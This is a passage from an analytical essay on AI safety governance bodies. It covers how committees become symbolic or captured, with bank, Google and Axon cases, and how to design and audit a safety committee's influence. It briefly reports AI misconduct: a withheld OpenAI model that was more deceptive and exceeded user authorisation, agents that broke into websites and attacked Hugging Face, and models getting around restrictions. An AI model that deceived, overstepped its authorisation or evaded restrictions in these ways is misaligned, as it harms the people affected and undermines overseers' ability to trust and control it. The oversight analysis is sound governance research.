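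Incident counts would be a weak substitute for loss data, because a company with a strong safety group may find and report more of its models' failures than a careless company does, and so appear more dangerous. Banks have a milder form of this problem. A strict risk officer may classify more loans as bad, but missed payments are hard to overlook for long, whereas a model that has got around its restrictions may leave no such sign.

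There are also too few AI companies for this kind of statistics. Stelling and colleagues found twelve developers with safety policies to score in late 2025. With twelve companies, the correlation between the strength of their risk functions and their losses would have to reach about 0.58 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, compared with 0.23 for 72 companies. Banks with an above-median index had lower tail risk on average, but they also tended to differ from the other banks in other ways, such as being larger. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore controlled for about a dozen other differences between the banks, which would be impossible with only twelve companies.

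A new law is unlikely to provide a better experiment soon. Balasubramanyan and colleagues had 94 banks, but they had to abandon one of their tests because too few banks were near the $50 billion threshold. A similar study of AI would need dozens of developers just above and just below some legal limit, but only a handful of companies make the most capable models. Those companies also copy one another and hire one another's staff, so a change at one may soon affect the others that researchers would compare it with.

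## How bodies become symbolic or captured

A symbolic governance body has no effect on decisions, while a captured one shifts them in favour of the aims it should be checking. Suppose a company would launch a model with a known flaw 70% of the time if it had no safety group. With a symbolic group, the rate stays at 70%. With a captured group, it might rise to 85%, because the group writes a reassuring assessment that wins over colleagues who had doubts.

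Symbolic and captured groups need nearly opposite remedies. A symbolic group may need more authority, earlier access or better staff, but giving these to a captured group would only make its reassurance more persuasive. The two failures are also easy to confuse in statistics. The risk committees that US law required banks to set up had no clear effect on average, which could mean that most were symbolic, or that some reduced risk while others encouraged it.

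### How a body loses its influence

A governance body can become symbolic without anyone intending it. Suppose an AI company sets up a committee to "advise on responsible AI". This mandate is so broad and noncommittal that each team can decide its own project is not what the committee is for. A team building a voice assistant for children does consult the committee, but only three weeks before launch, after signing contracts with toymakers. By then it is too late for the committee to suggest a different product, though it can still suggest a warning label.

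The team brings a summary of its test results that omits some conversations in which the assistant gave dangerous advice, because the team considered them unrealistic. Most members don't know what to ask for, but one member, a child psychologist, insists on reading the transcripts and holds up the meeting. When that member's term ends, the company looks for someone it considers more constructive. After a few such appointments, the members sincerely agree with the company without being pressured.

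The committee finally recommends parental controls, and the company thanks it. But nobody has the job of checking that the controls get built, so the members learn from a newspaper a year later that the engineers didn't build them.

Neglect can also make a governance body symbolic. *Designing AI governance structures*, a guide from the University of Technology Sydney, warns that without regular meetings, monitoring and reporting, even well-built structures offer only the appearance of governance.

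Superficial approval may also help AI projects go ahead. *Governance Readiness Gaps in Organizational AI Deployment* (dos Santos and Mosconi, 2026) found that surface approvals were associated with more deployment of AI, and substantive safeguards with less. This doesn't show that the approvals caused the deployment, since an organisation that uses more AI also has more to approve.

### Google's council and Axon's board

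Google's external AI council and the ethics board of the Taser maker Axon were both groups of outsiders who could only advise, so they are imperfect models for a safety group inside an AI company. But their failures were public, so more is known about how they happened.

Google announced an eight-member advisory council on 26 March 2019 (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*). The members would consider difficult cases under the company's AI principles, such as facial recognition, meet four times that year and publish a report on their discussions. Google did not explain in the announcement how it had chosen the members or what it would do with their advice.

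Google closed its AI ethics council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. BloombergQuint's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* reports that within a week, one person had declined the invitation to join. Nearly 2,500 employees signed a petition to remove a member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on gay and transgender people, immigration and the environment.

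MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* includes a dozen experts' explanations of what went wrong with the council. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University thought four meetings a year were too few to affect products that change so quickly. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness thought such a group needs the authority to refuse projects. Both criticisms are plausible, but the council closed too soon to show whether Google would have taken its advice.

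Google wanted a range of views on the council, not just people who would agree with it, and included one view that many of its staff found unacceptable. The staff had no formal authority over the council either, but in nine days they got more than they had asked for. Strategic contingencies theory would predict this, because Google could do without eight part-time advisers much more easily than 2,500 employees.

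Axon's board lasted several years and seems to have had real influence for some of that time. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members wrote that they had seen evidence of their influence in Axon's decisions to keep facial recognition out of its products, to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media, and to promote laws on licence plate readers. These are the members' own examples, and Axon might have made some of these choices without the board.

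In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Police would have used the drones only where a drone might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible trial would need.

On 2 June, soon after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places and use AI surveillance to activate them. Axon had consulted the board only about the small trial. The board had never evaluated this new use, according to Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, a later report by the members who resigned. Barry Friedman, the former chair, told The Markup in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that Axon's operating principles required it to consult the board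 before going public.

Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June, and Axon halted the project. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, had defended the announcement a few days earlier. According to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, Smith believed the drone could save lives and wanted the public to discuss it. The resignations and the publicity they attracted achieved at least a pause, which the members' vote had not. But the pause didn't last, as the former members' report describes Axon as still pursuing the weapon in 2023, and by that September the company had bought a maker of military drones.

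### A survey of 351 organisations

*Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* (Frimpong et al., 2026) provides evidence on how common symbolic arrangements are. It surveyed one senior person at each of 351 organisations in six regions about the organisation's AI governance roles, including their rank, authority and staff. About 73% of the organisations used AI, and another 14% planned to within 18 months. The study then sorted the organisations into four profiles using cluster analysis, which groups cases with similar answers.

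| Profile | Organisations | With no formal role | Average authority score | Self-rated maturity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance absence | 72 (20.5%) | 100% | 0.06 | 2.94 |
| Symbolic governance | 87 (24.8%) | 66.7% | 1.46 | 1.92 |
| Operational governance | 113 (32.2%) | 5.3% | 2.78 | 2.57 |
| Institutionalised governance | 79 (22.5%) | 1.3% | 3.51 | 3.81 |

In the operational profile, people with some authority and resources oversee AI as part of ordinary operations, but have little support from senior leaders. In the institutionalised profile, they have more authority, resources and support from senior leaders.

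Only about 29 organisations, or 8% of the sample, had a formal governance role that was classed as symbolic. The symbolic group made up a quarter of the sample, but two-thirds of it reported no formal role at all. The label refers to low authority and few resources, and the survey didn't measure whether these roles changed any decisions.

Respondents' own ratings were a poor guide to the maturity of their AI governance. Organisations with no governance roles rated themselves 2.94 out of 5 on average, above the 2.57 of organisations in the operational group. People who have never tried to govern AI may not recognise the gaps in their organisation's governance.

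The researchers surveyed senior managers chosen for their knowledge of how their organisations govern AI. Of the 285 who answered a question about authority, 58 (20%) said the highest AI governance role could approve or veto systems, and 39 (14%) called it symbolic. The most common answer to a question about who this role reported to was "not sure", given by 79 of 282 respondents.

The researchers found organisations through websites, job advertisements and professional networks, and asked respondents to forward the survey to others, so the sample was not random. They searched for phrases such as "AI governance committee", which probably led them to organisations with more governance than usual. Few respondents worked at technology companies. The researchers also chose among possible groupings partly by how easy they were to interpret. The survey is therefore better evidence that weak arrangements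 exist in many industries than of how common they are, particularly among AI developers.

### How symbols become proof of compliance

A symbolic body is most valuable to a company when outsiders accept its existence as proof of good conduct. The American sociologist of law Lauren Edelman explained how courts can come to do this. She called the process *legal endogeneity* because the organisations that have to obey a law help determine what it means.

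The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination at work only in general terms, so employers had to work out what compliance required. Their personnel managers and lawyers responded with grievance procedures, anti-harassment policies and formal evaluations. As more employers adopted these procedures, people inside organisations came to equate them with compliance, and lawyers cited them in court. Judges at first only mentioned the procedures, later treated them as relevant evidence, and in some cases inferred from them that an employer had not discriminated, without examining whether they worked. *When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, sets out this theory and tests it on federal court decisions.

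Krieger, Best and Edelman later used the same data, a representative sample of opinions from the first 35 years after the Act, to study who won. Employers were much more likely to win when judges relied uncritically on the presence of such procedures. The pattern was especially strong in opinions by liberal judges, so hostility to civil rights law can't explain it. But the result doesn't show how many cases the procedures decided, because a judge who has already decided for the employer may cite its grievance procedure as an additional reason.

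Edelman's theory helps explain why decoupling can last. If a grievance procedure protects an employer in court whether or not it works, the employer has less reason to make it work. An employee who loses in court because of the procedure also learns that using it is pointless, and so do their colleagues.

AI law has similar features. It often uses broad terms such as "adequate" and "appropriate", there is no agreed measure of how safe a model is, and companies employ lawyers and consultants to turn the rules into procedures. Suppose a model causes an accident, and the developer shows a court that its safety committee met twelve times and approved the release. A judge who can't assess the model may find the committee's minutes much easier to assess. If other developers learn that the minutes helped, they will keep similar ones. Judges and regulators can interrupt this by asking what the committee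 changed, but the company may not have kept the evidence needed to answer.

### Bank risk officers who favoured risk

The best-known evidence of capture inside companies comes from banks. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) covers the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010 and compares the derivatives holdings of banks with and without a chief risk officer (CRO). Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan, a share or a currency.

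Banks with a chief risk officer made substantially more use of the riskiest derivatives (credit derivatives, swaps and options that banks trade privately instead of on an exchange). They did not make more use of older, safer ones such as futures, which suggests that they weren't simply expanding all their trading.

Many banks had promoted their risk experts in response to new laws, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting scandal at Enron, an energy company. Chief executives wanted to show that they took risk seriously. The appointments may therefore have begun as symbols, but the officers seem to have had influence. Pernell and colleagues suggest two ways the appointments could have increased risk.

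One factor was the risk officers' own agenda. Risk experts had gained power in the crises of the 1980s and lost it in the boom of the 1990s, when executives worried less about failure. The experts responded by presenting themselves as people who could raise profits. They began to aim for the highest *risk-adjusted return*, the most profit for a given amount of risk. In a Newswise release about the study, Kim Pernell explains that they came to regard a bank's safety margin as a waste of shareholders' money, and derivatives as a tool for getting closer to the limit.

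Suppose a bank can survive a loss of $100 million, and its models predict that it will lose at most $60 million in a bad year. A cautious risk officer sees the other $40 million as protection in case the models are wrong. An officer who wants to maximise risk-adjusted returns may use the same models and stay within the same limit, but sees the $40 million as unused capacity and so leaves the bank no room for error.

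The other explanation is *moral licensing*, psychologists' term for people's tendency to behave worse after doing something good. Pernell and colleagues propose an organisational version, in which trading-desk managers policed themselves less once their firm appointed a CRO, because they believed someone else was looking after risk.

Even a good risk officer could leave a bank worse off if traders become less careful because they rely on the officer. Suppose traders reject 60% of reckless trades themselves, so 40% go ahead. The bank then appoints a chief risk officer who stops half of the reckless trades that reach the office. If the traders stay as careful as before, only 20% go ahead. If they now reject just 10% themselves, 45% go ahead, which is more than before the appointment. Nobody has captured the officer in this example, and a purely ceremonial officer would do even more harm if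 traders relaxed as much. An AI company could have the same problem if engineers stop looking for a model's dangers because they expect the safety group to find them.

Derivatives holdings can't show which explanation is right, because they would rise under both. The banks may also have planned to trade more credit derivatives before they appointed risk officers, since a bank with such plans has good reason to appoint one first. JP Morgan's holdings of credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between 2002, when it promoted a CRO, and 2008, but the whole market was growing very quickly in those years.

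Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with stronger risk functions had lower tail risk, which seems to conflict with this finding, but those banks also traded more derivatives. A bank can use swaps to protect itself as well as to speculate, and a large holding doesn't necessarily lead to a large loss. The first study looked at whether a bank had a CRO, while Ellul and Yerramilli looked mainly at the CRO's standing and the board's oversight. Together, the studies better support the claim that banks with risk officers made more use of risky products than the claim that risk officers made banks more likely to fail.

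### The price of being useful

*The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (Dobbin, 2016) describes how risk experts tried to secure their position. They offered strategies that would satisfy regulators and also raise risk-adjusted returns, rather than exaggerating what the law required, as compliance staff sometimes do. Executives had an obvious reason to want such help.

Executives have little reason to consult a safety group that never helps with anything they want. But if the group's standing comes from helping them launch products, it has a reason to find that products are ready. Risk staff can also lose independence when they design reports with business managers, who can then influence what the reports treat as a risk.

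Suppose an AI company's safety group develops a test that persuades hospitals to buy the company's model, so the executives give the group ten more staff to extend the test to other customers. A year later, one of the new staff discovers that the test misses a common and dangerous error. If the group reports this, the company could lose its hospital contracts and the group could lose its new budget. The group may still report it, but it now has an incentive not to look hard for such problems.

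In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) found similar pressures in technology companies. They observed the industry and interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. Most interviewees were what the researchers call "ethics owners", people whose official jobs include some responsibility for ethics. Nearly all said their roles existed mainly because of outside pressure. Their task was to turn outsiders' criticism of the industry into practices the industry would accept.

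The researchers identify three beliefs that limited what the ethics owners could do. The first, meritocracy, holds that talented people can handle any problem, so engineers became the judges of their own products' ethics and could dismiss a possible harm as technically unrealistic. The second, a belief in technological solutions, led companies to look for checklists and software that would settle ethical problems, though a completed checklist can make the work seem finished. The third, market fundamentalism, meant that ethics must not reduce profits. A senior research leader warned that if a process is a roadblock and adds no value, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to."

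Ethics owners had good reasons to work within these beliefs. Engineers are more likely to cooperate on a familiar kind of problem, such as measuring whether an algorithm makes more errors for one group of people than another. But measuring a facial recognition system's errors doesn't help anyone decide whether to sell the system to an authoritarian government. Metcalf told MIT Technology Review that companies welcome the daily work of reducing harm but are terrified of judgements that might end a product line.

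A governance body's purpose can also shift without anyone noticing. Metcalf and colleagues cite Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, which killed the crew. Engineers and managers had followed their risk procedures conscientiously, but over time they came to treat repeated signs of danger as normal. NASA at least had a clear list of intolerable outcomes, such as loss of life, while the technology companies had no equivalent. AI developers' danger thresholds could now serve as such a list, provided the companies don't raise a threshold whenever a model gets near it.

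The study relied on ethics owners' accounts of their own work and didn't compare decisions made with and without them. It may also understate their influence. The researchers point out that companies rarely discuss products they decided not to launch, so outsiders may not see an ethics owner's greatest successes.

### Can symbolic or friendly bodies work?

A symbolic body may gain substance later. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, could at first only make recommendations but later gained authority over releases. People hired for appearances may take their jobs seriously, and critics can quote the company's promises back to it. After an accident, executives who want help quickly may turn to a committee that already has members and a regular meeting.

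Axon's board shows that such gains can also disappear. It seems to have influenced several products despite having no binding power, but its influence depended on Axon's willingness to consult it. Researchers know little about when symbols become effective. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of Edelman's book on the subject, lists this among the questions for future research. Frimpong and colleagues likewise call for studies that follow organisations over time, since their own survey captured only one moment. For now, the chance that a weak body will improve is a reason to strengthen it instead of abolishing it, but not a reason to trust it before it improves.

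Supporters of close cooperation object that overseers who share a company's aims may do better than hostile ones, because they hear about problems from colleagues earlier and understand which changes are practical. Goethebank's risk officers gained their place in strategic discussions by accepting some responsibility for the results. After Google closed its council, Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University argued instead that friendly in-house partnerships offer insight at best and cover for the company at worst, and that trust in technology companies requires empowering their antagonists.

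Jones's argument is stronger for outside critics than for internal staff. A journalist or campaigner can be useful without a company's cooperation, but a safety group that can't get test results has little basis for opposing the company. Internal staff can also share a company's aims without being captured. An aircraft inspector may want the airline to prosper as much as its managers do, and is captured only if they start to treat an on-time departure as a reason to pass a doubtful engine.

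The experience of Canadian banks suggests that risk officers do not always encourage risk. Many Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers before the financial crisis, but they had much less trouble with derivatives than American banks did. Pernell told the University of Toronto that this was a puzzle. Canadian risk officers may have had a different professional agenda, or chief executives and large investors may have restrained them. If the second explanation is right, even a risk officer who wants to maximise returns does less harm where other powerful people want caution.

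## Designing a body and testing whether it has influence

A company that sets up a governance body has to decide which decisions the body will inform, what it can offer that others can't, at what points work must wait for its input, what it can stop and who can overrule it. Some of these choices conflict. The company also needs a way to check afterwards whether the body changes any decisions, because its members may sincerely but wrongly believe that it does.

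### Redesigning an advisory committee

Suppose an AI developer with 600 employees releases a new model about every four months and smaller updates every week. Its safety advisory committee has four professors and three senior managers. They meet for one afternoon each quarter to discuss a summary from the research department, then write the chief executive a letter.

The committee loses most of its potential influence just because it meets so rarely. If a launch decision stays open for two weeks and the committee meets every 13 weeks, the chance that a meeting falls in that period is about 15%. Otherwise the members are commenting on something the company has already decided. Monthly meetings would raise the chance to nearly half, but the members would still depend on the research department's summary, and the company could still decide without waiting for their letter.

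| Choice | Old committee | Redesigned committee |
|---|---|---|
| Decision it informs | "Responsible AI" in general | Whether a model may go beyond the research team, and on what conditions |
| What only it supplies | Nothing in particular | Results from private tests and a judgement of the combined risk |
| Where work waits | Nowhere | The deployment system grants no access without the committee's answer |
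| What it may stop | Nothing | Any wider use of a model, for up to 30 days |
| Who can overrule it | Anyone, by ignoring the letter | A majority of the directors who don't work for the company, in writing |

The redesigned committee informs one decision, so no team can assume that its project is another group's responsibility. The decision first arises when a model is about to leave the research team's isolated environment, and again when the company wants to give it new tools or a new group of users. At the first point, the committee has test results to discuss, but no customers depend on the model yet. Before training starts, the committee also sends the researchers a one-page forecast of the safeguards it expects to ask for. Nobody has to wait for the forecast, but it lets the researchers make changes while they are still easy to make.

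Three full-time testers work for the committee and keep a set of tests that the model's builders never see. The builders may be better engineers, but they can't run tests they haven't seen, so product managers can't replace the testers with the company's own researchers. Product managers could still replace the testers with an outside evaluator, so the committee, not the product managers, should commission any outside tests.

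The committee has three working days to answer a request about a minor change and fifteen for a new model. If it misses the deadline, a minor change is automatically approved, so that a backlog doesn't hold up the whole company. A new model is automatically refused, because otherwise executives could get a launch through by keeping the committee busy.

The power to postpone a decision for 30 days may give a committee more influence than a permanent veto, which members would hesitate to use and executives would have more reason to fight. A month is long enough to run further tests or repair a filter, and few directors would want to abolish a committee over a delay that short. After 30 days the decision returns to the chief executive, who must answer the committee's objections in writing and send the answer to the board.

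Someone must be able to overrule the committee in an emergency, so the outside directors can end a postponement early if they give their reasons. The chief executive cannot, because the committee has just stopped the chief executive's own launch. The outside directors also appoint the chair for a single three-year term. The three senior managers still attend meetings but no longer vote.

### Where the choices conflict

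Testers who sit with the researchers hear about problems early but may start to take the researchers' side. The company can have one of the committee's three testers work beside the researchers on each model while the other two judge it, and rotate the roles between models. The tester who worked with the researchers answers questions but has no say in the verdict. This leaves the committee with a third fewer testers to judge each model, and those two know it less well than the tester who worked with the researchers.

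Faster reviews are less thorough. Suppose a three-day test finds 60% of serious defects and a fifteen-day test finds 90%. If one minor update in 50 has a serious defect, the longer test catches one more defect for every 2,000 extra days of testing. If one new model in five has one, the longer test needs only 200 extra days to catch one more. A committee that tests everything for fifteen days will use up its capacity on minor updates, while one that promises every answer in three days will miss more defects in new models, where they are most common.

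The power to stop a launch also makes people more careful about what they tell the committee. An engineer might mention a half-understood failure to a committee that only advises, but wait until someone has explained the failure before telling one that can stop the launch. The tester who works with the researchers could promise to keep early doubts confidential unless they point to serious danger. That exception is necessary, but engineers will know about it, so some doubts will still reach the committee late.

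A committee with a clear remit can miss new dangers that fall outside it. The redesigned committee knows which decision it has to inform, but it might never hear of an experiment inside the research environment, which is where OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face began. The company could send the committee every report of a model getting around a restriction, whatever stage the model had reached, but the testers would then spend part of their time reading reports that lead to no decision.

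A company with 40 employees would choose differently. Its safety staff would already be close to the work, but independence would be hard to achieve because almost anyone able to judge the model helped to build it. One employee could run the tests, an outside evaluator could repeat the important ones, and a director from outside the company could have the right to postpone a launch. A thirty-day delay might last longer than the company could pay its staff without new income, so ten days would be more realistic. If the company builds on another developer's model, it can start from that developer's test results and test mainly what it has changed.

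A company with 10,000 employees can afford independent experts but may not know what all its teams are doing. It needs testers in each division and a single register of every model in use and the tools each model can access. Its committee could hear only the most serious cases, so it would also have to write rules for the rest and check a sample of those cases. A company this large would have other people who could do the testers' work, so the private tests matter more for keeping the committee hard to replace.

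### Counting the decisions a body changed

Suppose the redesigned committee completes 40 reviews in its first year. It approves 22 plans unchanged, attaches conditions to 12, delays 4 and refuses 2. It could report that it changed 18 of the 40 plans, or 45%.

A count of the changes made after committee review includes some the company would have made anyway. To exclude those, each team files a plan before it consults the committee, listing the launch date, the users, the safeguards and any changes it is already preparing. The filing system records when the plan was filed and prevents later edits. Six months after each review, an auditor compares the plan with the committee's answer and with what the company did.

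The auditor finds that 10 of the 18 changes would have happened anyway. One team, for example, had already postponed its launch by two weeks because it was short of computers when the committee recommended the same delay. The directors later overruled the committee on three of the other eight.

| | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Plans the committee reviewed | 40 |
| Plans it asked the company to change | 18 |
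| Changes the teams had already planned | 10 |
| Other changes the directors overruled | 3 |
| Changes attributable to the committee | 5 |

The committee thus changed 5 of 40 decisions, or 12.5%. This method applies Dahl's comparison in practice, using the recorded plan as a proxy for what the company would have done without the committee's recommendation.

Whether 12.5% is a lot depends on which five decisions the committee changed. Keeping one dangerous model from the public could justify the committee's whole budget, while adding five warning labels might not. The auditor should describe each change, what it cost the company, and which danger it reduced or increased.

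The directors shouldn't read much into small movements in the figure. Five changes in 40 reviews are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 4% to 27%, so a rise to eight changes the following year might not mean the committee's influence had grown.

### Why the count can be too low or too high

The count is too low if teams adjust their plans before review because they expect the committee to object. Suppose eight of the 22 teams whose plans passed unchanged had already added a safeguard for that reason. The committee would then have influenced 13 decisions, or 32.5%. Teams may also have planned some of the ten changes that were "coming anyway" because they expected objections. If that was true of four of them, the total rises to 17 decisions, or 42.5%, more than three times the original count.

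The company could measure this effect with an experiment on low-risk plans. Before teams write their plans, it would tell a randomly chosen half of the teams to expect a full review and the rest to expect only automated checks. If 30% of the first group's plans include an extra safeguard and only 10% of the second group's do, the prospect of a full review raised the share by roughly 20 percentage points. The experiment would leave out the most important cases, because the company couldn't responsibly exempt its most dangerous models from review. In those cases, the auditor can compare the filed plan with the team's earlier drafts and ask the engineers why they changed it.

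The count overstates the committee's influence if teams refer their easy cases and decide the difficult ones themselves. If the company made another 20 decisions of the same kind without consulting the committee, its share falls to 5 out of 60, or 8.3%, and those 20 may have included the most dangerous models. Teams can also inflate the count by asking for more than they want. A product manager who needs access for 10,000 customers might file a plan for 50,000 and let the committee cut it to 10,000. The auditor would record a change even though the product manager got what they wanted. Earlier drafts and sales forecasts could show that the request was inflated.

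A record without refusals is weak evidence of whether a committee has influence. The committee may approve everything, teams may have learned to fix their plans before submitting them, or nobody may have submitted a plan bad enough to refuse. The record may also be due to chance. A strict committee that refuses 5% of plans on average has a 13% chance of refusing none in 40 reviews, and a 54% chance of refusing none in 12. Refusals are also weak evidence of influence if managers already wanted to cancel the projects.

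An auditor could learn more by slipping the committee an invented plan with a serious flaw in its safety evidence. If the committee approves it, the members are not reading closely enough to have much useful influence. If they catch the flaw, the auditor knows they read carefully, but not whether executives would have listened.

### OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

In autumn 2026, two companies publicly held back their own work for safety reasons. Outsiders can compare each decision with what the company had planned, but they have far less information than an auditor would.

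OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

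OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, so scrapping it was a real change of plan, and one that hurt the company. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI kept the base model for later versions, so it gave up one release rather than the whole investment.

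It is much less clear who made the decision. Jain explained the decision to journalists, but Jackson attributes it only to OpenAI and calls it "seemingly unilateral". Jackson does not mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The chief executive would normally decide, but either body could have determined the outcome. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said that "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made".

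The people who ran the evaluations probably had some influence, whoever made the final decision. Without their results, executives might not have known before the launch that the new model was more deceptive than the old one. But this is a guess about what OpenAI would otherwise have done, and product testers might have noticed the same behaviour.

OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious that month. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, lists several recent incidents besides the attack on Hugging Face: OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian health statistics site and US government websites, and had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Jackson adds that OpenAI had already paused work on other models over similar concerns, and that investors seemed to react badly to talk of unsafe models. Without these pressures, the same test results might not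 have stopped the release.

OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but we don't know who set the bar or when. If the safety staff wrote down a minimum score before the tests, and executives then followed it even though it meant giving up a launch, that would be good evidence of the staff's influence. If executives chose the bar after seeing the results, they may have used the safety staff's findings to support their own decision. Jain told journalists that OpenAI has to find a line between keeping a model within its instructions and letting it give up too easily, which suggests that judgement played some part.

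### Anthropic's delay of pretraining

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the delay alongside proposals for new laws. According to the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), training would start in January instead of November, mainly so that Anthropic could improve the model's alignment and better protect it from theft. No incident had prompted the delay.

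Amodei announced the decision to delay with the words "we recently decided" and did not say in that passage who "we" were. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop models, so the officer may well have taken part. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has been entitled to regular briefings since April and may have heard about the delay in advance. When Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February, it said it wanted to make its decision-making more transparent and accountable. It could easily have done that here by naming the people who proposed and approved the delay.

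Anthropic had planned to start in November, so its schedule did change, but the chief executive had wanted to slow down for some time. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. The essay is somewhat like a plan filed before a review, because it records what he wanted beforehand. An auditor who found it would hesitate to credit a governance body with a delay two months later, unless the body had persuaded Amodei in the first place or had determined the length of the delay. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reports that two developments had changed his mind, neither of them advice from a governance body: AI's growing part in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face.

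Outside pressure may also have contributed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes several safety researchers breaking with the company and more than 100 protesters gathering at its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) dates the listing to 19 November, eleven days before the announcement. Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the news, so shareholders don't seem to have expected the delay to do the company much harm.

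A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model only because it had finished pretraining others and needed its computers for the next stage of their training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. The company's other measures also make it less likely that the delay was only for show. It was moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and had limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more tests (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

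The length of a delay is a poor measure of its effect. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Rojas notes that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up some of the lost time, though far from all. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses a forecasting model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and considers this a slight underestimate.

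A less noticeable decision may matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. A body that had proposed the 14-day wait could therefore deserve more credit than one that had proposed the six-week delay, but a simple count would treat them as equal.

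Nobody knows yet whether the pretraining delay will last as long as Anthropic intends. Amodei has said it may last longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If pretraining starts on time, it will matter whether anyone who thought the safeguards inadequate had the authority to object.

### Records to ask for

Better records would have answered most of the open questions about both decisions. A board, an auditor or a regulator could ask an AI company for:

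- the plan for each model before the governance body saw it, with its date, and any earlier drafts
- a list of similar decisions that did not go to the body, with the name of whoever decided that they needn't
- the test results the body received, when it received them, and any results that the testing staff considered important but left out
- minimum scores and other standards for a release, with the dates on which the company set or changed them
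- the body's advice, including the objections of members who disagreed
- the final decision, the name of the person who made it and the reasons for any departure from the advice
- later overrides, and evidence that staff carried out the body's conditions
- changes to the body's members, budget and remit, with the reasons for them
- for a pause in training, the schedule before and after the decision, and what the company used its computers for in the meantime

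The board can ask for all of these but should look first at the overrides and the decisions that bypassed the body, because executives are least likely to volunteer them. An auditor can follow a random sample of decisions from first draft to final result. A regulator may normally need only yearly totals, but it should be able to demand the original documents after an accident. The dates on those documents matter more then, because the company has more reason to rewrite its account.

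Amodei proposes legislation, quoted by Lifland, that would require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally. These assessments would produce dated evidence at two points where the public now sees very little. But the company would still write them. Ball quotes Amodei admitting that even in Anthropic's published reports, which run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei also wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. They could check whether a plan existed before the governance body reviewed it, and whether the company applied the safeguards it reported.

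Detailed records can also make people less frank. If engineers expect a regulator or a court to read their early doubts, they may stop writing them down, and the governance body will learn less. A company can reduce this problem by recording the plan, the advice and the decision in full while letting staff discuss unfinished ideas without minutes. An auditor can then ask the people involved about anything the documents don't explain, preferably within a few months, while they still remember what they intended.
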